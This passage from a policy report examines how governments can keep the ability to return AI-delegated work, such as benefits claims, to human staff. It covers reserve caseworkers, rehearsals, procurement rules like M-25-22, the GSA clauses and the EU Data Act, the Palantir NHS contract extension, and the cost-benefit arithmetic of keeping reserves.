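The fallback may be weaker than the commercial model. If the office runs its test set on both, it will know in advance which claims the fallback can handle and which it would have to leave to staff. The engineers could spend most of their time maintaining the connections to the payment system, which the office needs with either model.

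### Keeping the option to return work to people

The earlier example assumed that each experienced caseworker could train two recruits a year and that nobody left. On the same assumptions, the office could get back to 200 caseworkers sooner by keeping more of its experienced ones.

| Caseworkers kept | Share of claims they decide | Yearly cost | Time to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | £0.5m | 2.7 years |
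| 20 | 10% | £1m | 2.1 years |
| 40 | 20% | £2m | 1.5 years |
| 80 | 40% | £4m | 10 months |

Each doubling of the team saves about seven and a half months but costs twice as much as the previous one. The first few caseworkers are worth the most because without them nobody could train the recruits.

The caseworkers should decide their claims without seeing the AI's answer. In Michigan, employees who started from the computer's finding of fraud were wrong almost half the time. Independent decisions on a random sample also let the office continuously measure the AI's error rate, so the £1 million a year pays for quality control as well as insurance.

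Written procedures let recruits learn faster, as long as somebody updates them when the rules change. The caseworkers who still decide claims are the most likely to notice that a page is out of date.

A rehearsal tests whether all of this works. Suppose the office switches the AI off for a week. About 2,000 claims arrive, but its 20 caseworkers can decide only 200, so they take the most urgent. The AI clears the other 1,800 when it comes back on, and most claimants wait no more than a week longer than usual. In return, the office might learn that caseworkers can no longer enter a payment themselves, or that nobody has agreed which claims are urgent.

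Some rehearsals should keep the system running but plant errors in its results. Canada had prepared mainly for its Phoenix pay system to stop working, but the system kept running and paid people the wrong amounts. An office could put wrong decisions in copies of real claims, then time how long staff take to notice them and to stop the payments.

### How the US Navy relearned to navigate by the stars

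Organisations can sometimes recover a skill they have handed over to a machine. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's location from the sun and stars. Satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. The academy brought back basic lessons in the 2015-16 academic year because officers feared that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

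The Navy had advantages that a benefits office would lack. The stars had not changed in 17 years, the textbooks were still correct, and government astronomers still published the tables that navigators need. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, because its students needed it to qualify as ship's officers. If a benefits office stopped deciding claims for 17 years, most of the rules would have changed and no other organisation would be teaching them.

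The Navy also settled for less capable navigation than satellites had provided. A sextant works only when the sky is clear, and a good sighting gives a position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to get a ship home but not to aim a missile.

A government could plan for a similarly basic service if its AI failed. The benefits office could keep paying existing claimants last month's amount and use its caseworkers for new claims from people with no other income. It would have to correct some payments later, but it could manage for a while with far fewer than 200 people.

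### What the rules now require

The main American rule is memorandum M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which the White House budget office issued that April. It applies to AI contracts that federal agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. Where applicable, contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as portable data and models, the supplier's help in passing on its knowledge, and rights to code and models produced under the contract. When agencies test an AI system independently, they must use their own data and should keep it from the supplier.

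Most of this helps an agency change supplier, and the rights to code and models also help it take control in-house. The memo does not require agencies to keep staff who could do the work themselves. It also exempts national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The federal buying agency, GSA, has drafted contract language for some of these aims. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government ownership of its data, its prompts and any custom models. It would also have let agencies export their data in open formats and run their own automated tests at any time. Before replacing a major version of a model, the contractor would have had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency 30 days with both the old and new versions.

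Those terms help an agency change supplier more than they help it take control in-house, because the supplier keeps the base model. The draft also required suppliers to delete the government's data and custom models when a contract ended, unless the agency said otherwise, so an agency that forgot to export its custom model first could lose it. The 30 days' access would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models the same day.

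Another clause required contractors to use only American AI, which would have ruled out many of the strongest open-weight models. GSA published a revised draft in June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applied only where a large language model processes government data. The law firm Crowell reports in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that GSA also withdrew a demand to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", similar to the wording that had divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI. If it did, agencies would find it harder to keep an open-weight fallback.

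Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final language took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the language combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends the same combination to private companies, because a customer who knows when a model will disappear still doesn't know whether the next one works.

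The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave. The law probably covers most AI models used over the internet. A provider can require at most two months' notice, and must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, though they can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

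The Data Act mainly helps customers change supplier. It also covers a move to the customer's own computers, but the customer takes its data and not the provider's model. The ban on switching charges does not apply to services built mostly for one customer, and a program that encodes one country's housing benefit rules could well be one. Like the American rules, this part of the Data Act governs contracts and does nothing to keep people able to do the work, so the hardest degree of reversal depends on staffing budgets.

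### The break point in Palantir's NHS contract

A contract with good exit terms came up for decision in England in 2026. Palantir leads the group of companies that supplies the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data that hospitals hold in different places to help with tasks such as scheduling operations. The platform is mainly data software, not an AI model, but its contract tests the kind of terms that governments now want in AI contracts.

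NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists several protections. The NHS can export its data at any time, and the contract has terms for moving services to another supplier or back to the NHS. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned and the products its staff built, while Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry, the software the platform runs on. NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national products. Hospitals' patient records stay in separate systems, which would make it easier to manage without the platform. The contract also requires yearly tests of restoring the service after an outage, but these don't rehearse leaving it.

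Palantir's contract began in March 2024 and committed the government to only three years, with options to extend it to 2031. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the government could therefore leave in March 2027 if it told Palantir by December 2026. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged ministers to leave and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier.

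Ministers extended the contract to 2029 instead. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a review had found that switching within four months would be too disruptive. According to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026), the health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and told MPs on 16 November that a new tender would start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months.

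The campaign group Foxglove opposes Palantir's role in the NHS and disputes that reasoning. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) points to a clause that obliges Palantir to help for up to 24 months after the contract ends. Ministers could have ended the contract in March 2027 and used that help while they found a replacement. If the clause works as Foxglove describes, this is a good argument against the four-month deadline. The NHS would still have relied on Palantir in the meantime, but Palantir would have known that it was leaving. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) says the extension looks like lock-in.

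Ministers may also have wanted to keep a service they considered useful, so the extension alone does not prove lock-in. But if the four-month deadline was the main obstacle, the government created much of that obstacle itself. An 18-month tender would have had to start by September 2025 to finish before the break point, and earlier to leave time for a handover. The Institute for Government advises planning two years ahead, which would have meant starting in March 2025.

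The next deadline is tight too. If the new tender starts in July 2027, it will finish around January 2029, two months before the extension runs out in March, but if it starts in October 2027, it will finish too late. In that case, the government could use the 24 months of help or one of the remaining one-year options, and Palantir would stay longer. Frith did not say whether the company may bid again.

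### What a reserve is worth

A reserve here means any staff, software or computers that a government keeps in case it has to reverse a delegation. A reserve is worth keeping if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of needing it multiplied by the cost it would avoid.

Suppose a large agency would lose £180 million if it had to return its work to people without preparation, and £30 million if it had a reserve. The reserve would save it £150 million. If the chance of needing the reserve in any year is 5%, the agency should be willing to pay up to 5% of £150 million, or £7.5 million a year, to maintain it.

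| Yearly chance of needing the reserve | Most it is worth per year | Chance of not needing it for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £1.5m | 90% |
| 2% | £3m | 82% |
| 5% | £7.5m | 60% |
| 10% | £15m | 35% |
| 20% | £30m | 11% |

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of a failure. Researchers have found 61 cancelled systems but don't know how many were running, and an agency's own record will not help for decades. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without a failure are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 63%. Ruling out a chance of 5% would take 59 years without a failure.

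The agency can instead calculate how likely the event would have to be for the reserve to be worth its cost. A reserve that costs £3 million a year and would save £150 million if the event happened breaks even at an annual chance of 2%, or once in 50 years. Officials who can't say whether the chance is 3% or 8% can still agree that it is above 2%, which is enough to justify the reserve. If they think 1% and 10% are equally plausible, they should use the average, 5.5%, which justifies spending up to £8.25 million a year. That is five and a half times what a 1% chance would justify, so a small reserve is usually a safer choice than none when opinions differ widely.

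The calculation also depends on the reserve working. If an untested reserve has a 50% chance of working, it is worth £3.75 million a year instead of £7.5 million. Rehearsals that raised the chance to 90% would add £3 million a year to its value, probably far more than the rehearsals would cost.

A reserve can save money even if the agency never uses it. In the earlier model of hold-up, every £100 million in the cost of taking work back let a supplier charge up to £5 million a year more, so a reserve that cut this cost by £150 million would lower the maximum extra charge by £7.5 million a year. The agency would save less than this where competition between AI companies already keeps prices down.

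By the same rule, the cheap safeguards are easier to justify for the benefits office. If it has a 10% chance each year of losing its AI supplier, spending £100,000 a year on them is justified if they would avoid at least £1 million of disruption. Losing the use of all AI is less likely. If the chance is 1% a year, keeping 20 caseworkers for £1 million a year would have to avoid £100 million of disruption, which is a lot for an office of this size. At 5%, the figure is £20 million. The case for keeping the caseworkers is therefore much stronger if the office also values their checks on the AI.

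### Would a reserve survive, and would it work?

Reserves are easy to cut in a budget squeeze. Even with a 5% chance of needing one each year, the agency will most likely have spent £75 million after ten years and never used it. Britain closed its in-house consultancy less than two years after opening it, during a drive to reduce civil service numbers.

A reserve of staff is more likely to survive if other people rely on its work every week. Caseworkers who decide a tenth of the claims and report the AI's error rate are harder to cut than a team that waits for an emergency. Legislators can also require the work, as Michigan's did when they made employees examine fraud cases independently. But a law cannot ensure that employees actually examine the cases, and a short-staffed department may let them sign off without doing so.

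Another objection is that staff who mostly supervise a machine will lose their skill anyway. Deciding a share of cases without AI should help, but it may not be enough if the same people use AI for the rest. The Polish colonoscopy study provides some evidence of this, though it isn't conclusive. That is a reason for the office to have 20 caseworkers decide claims full time without AI, instead of having 200 officials each do so for a few weeks a year. The drawback is that fewer people would be ready to help in the first month of an emergency.

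Human work can also be slower and less accurate, and the public would bear the consequences. If people got 5% of claims wrong and the AI 2%, having people decide 10,000 claims a year would produce 300 extra mistakes. Claimants might also wait weeks for an answer that the AI could give the same day.

The office can avoid most of this harm by letting the AI decide those claims as well and paying claimants at once. Caseworkers would decide the same claims separately, and a senior official would review the differences. Caseworkers may take less care when their decisions don't count, so the office could make a few hundred of their decisions binding each year.

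Some services don't justify a human reserve. If a tool that summarises meetings stopped working, officials would take notes again, and the public would probably not notice. A reserve matters more where an interruption would quickly leave people without money or care and where new staff take years to train.
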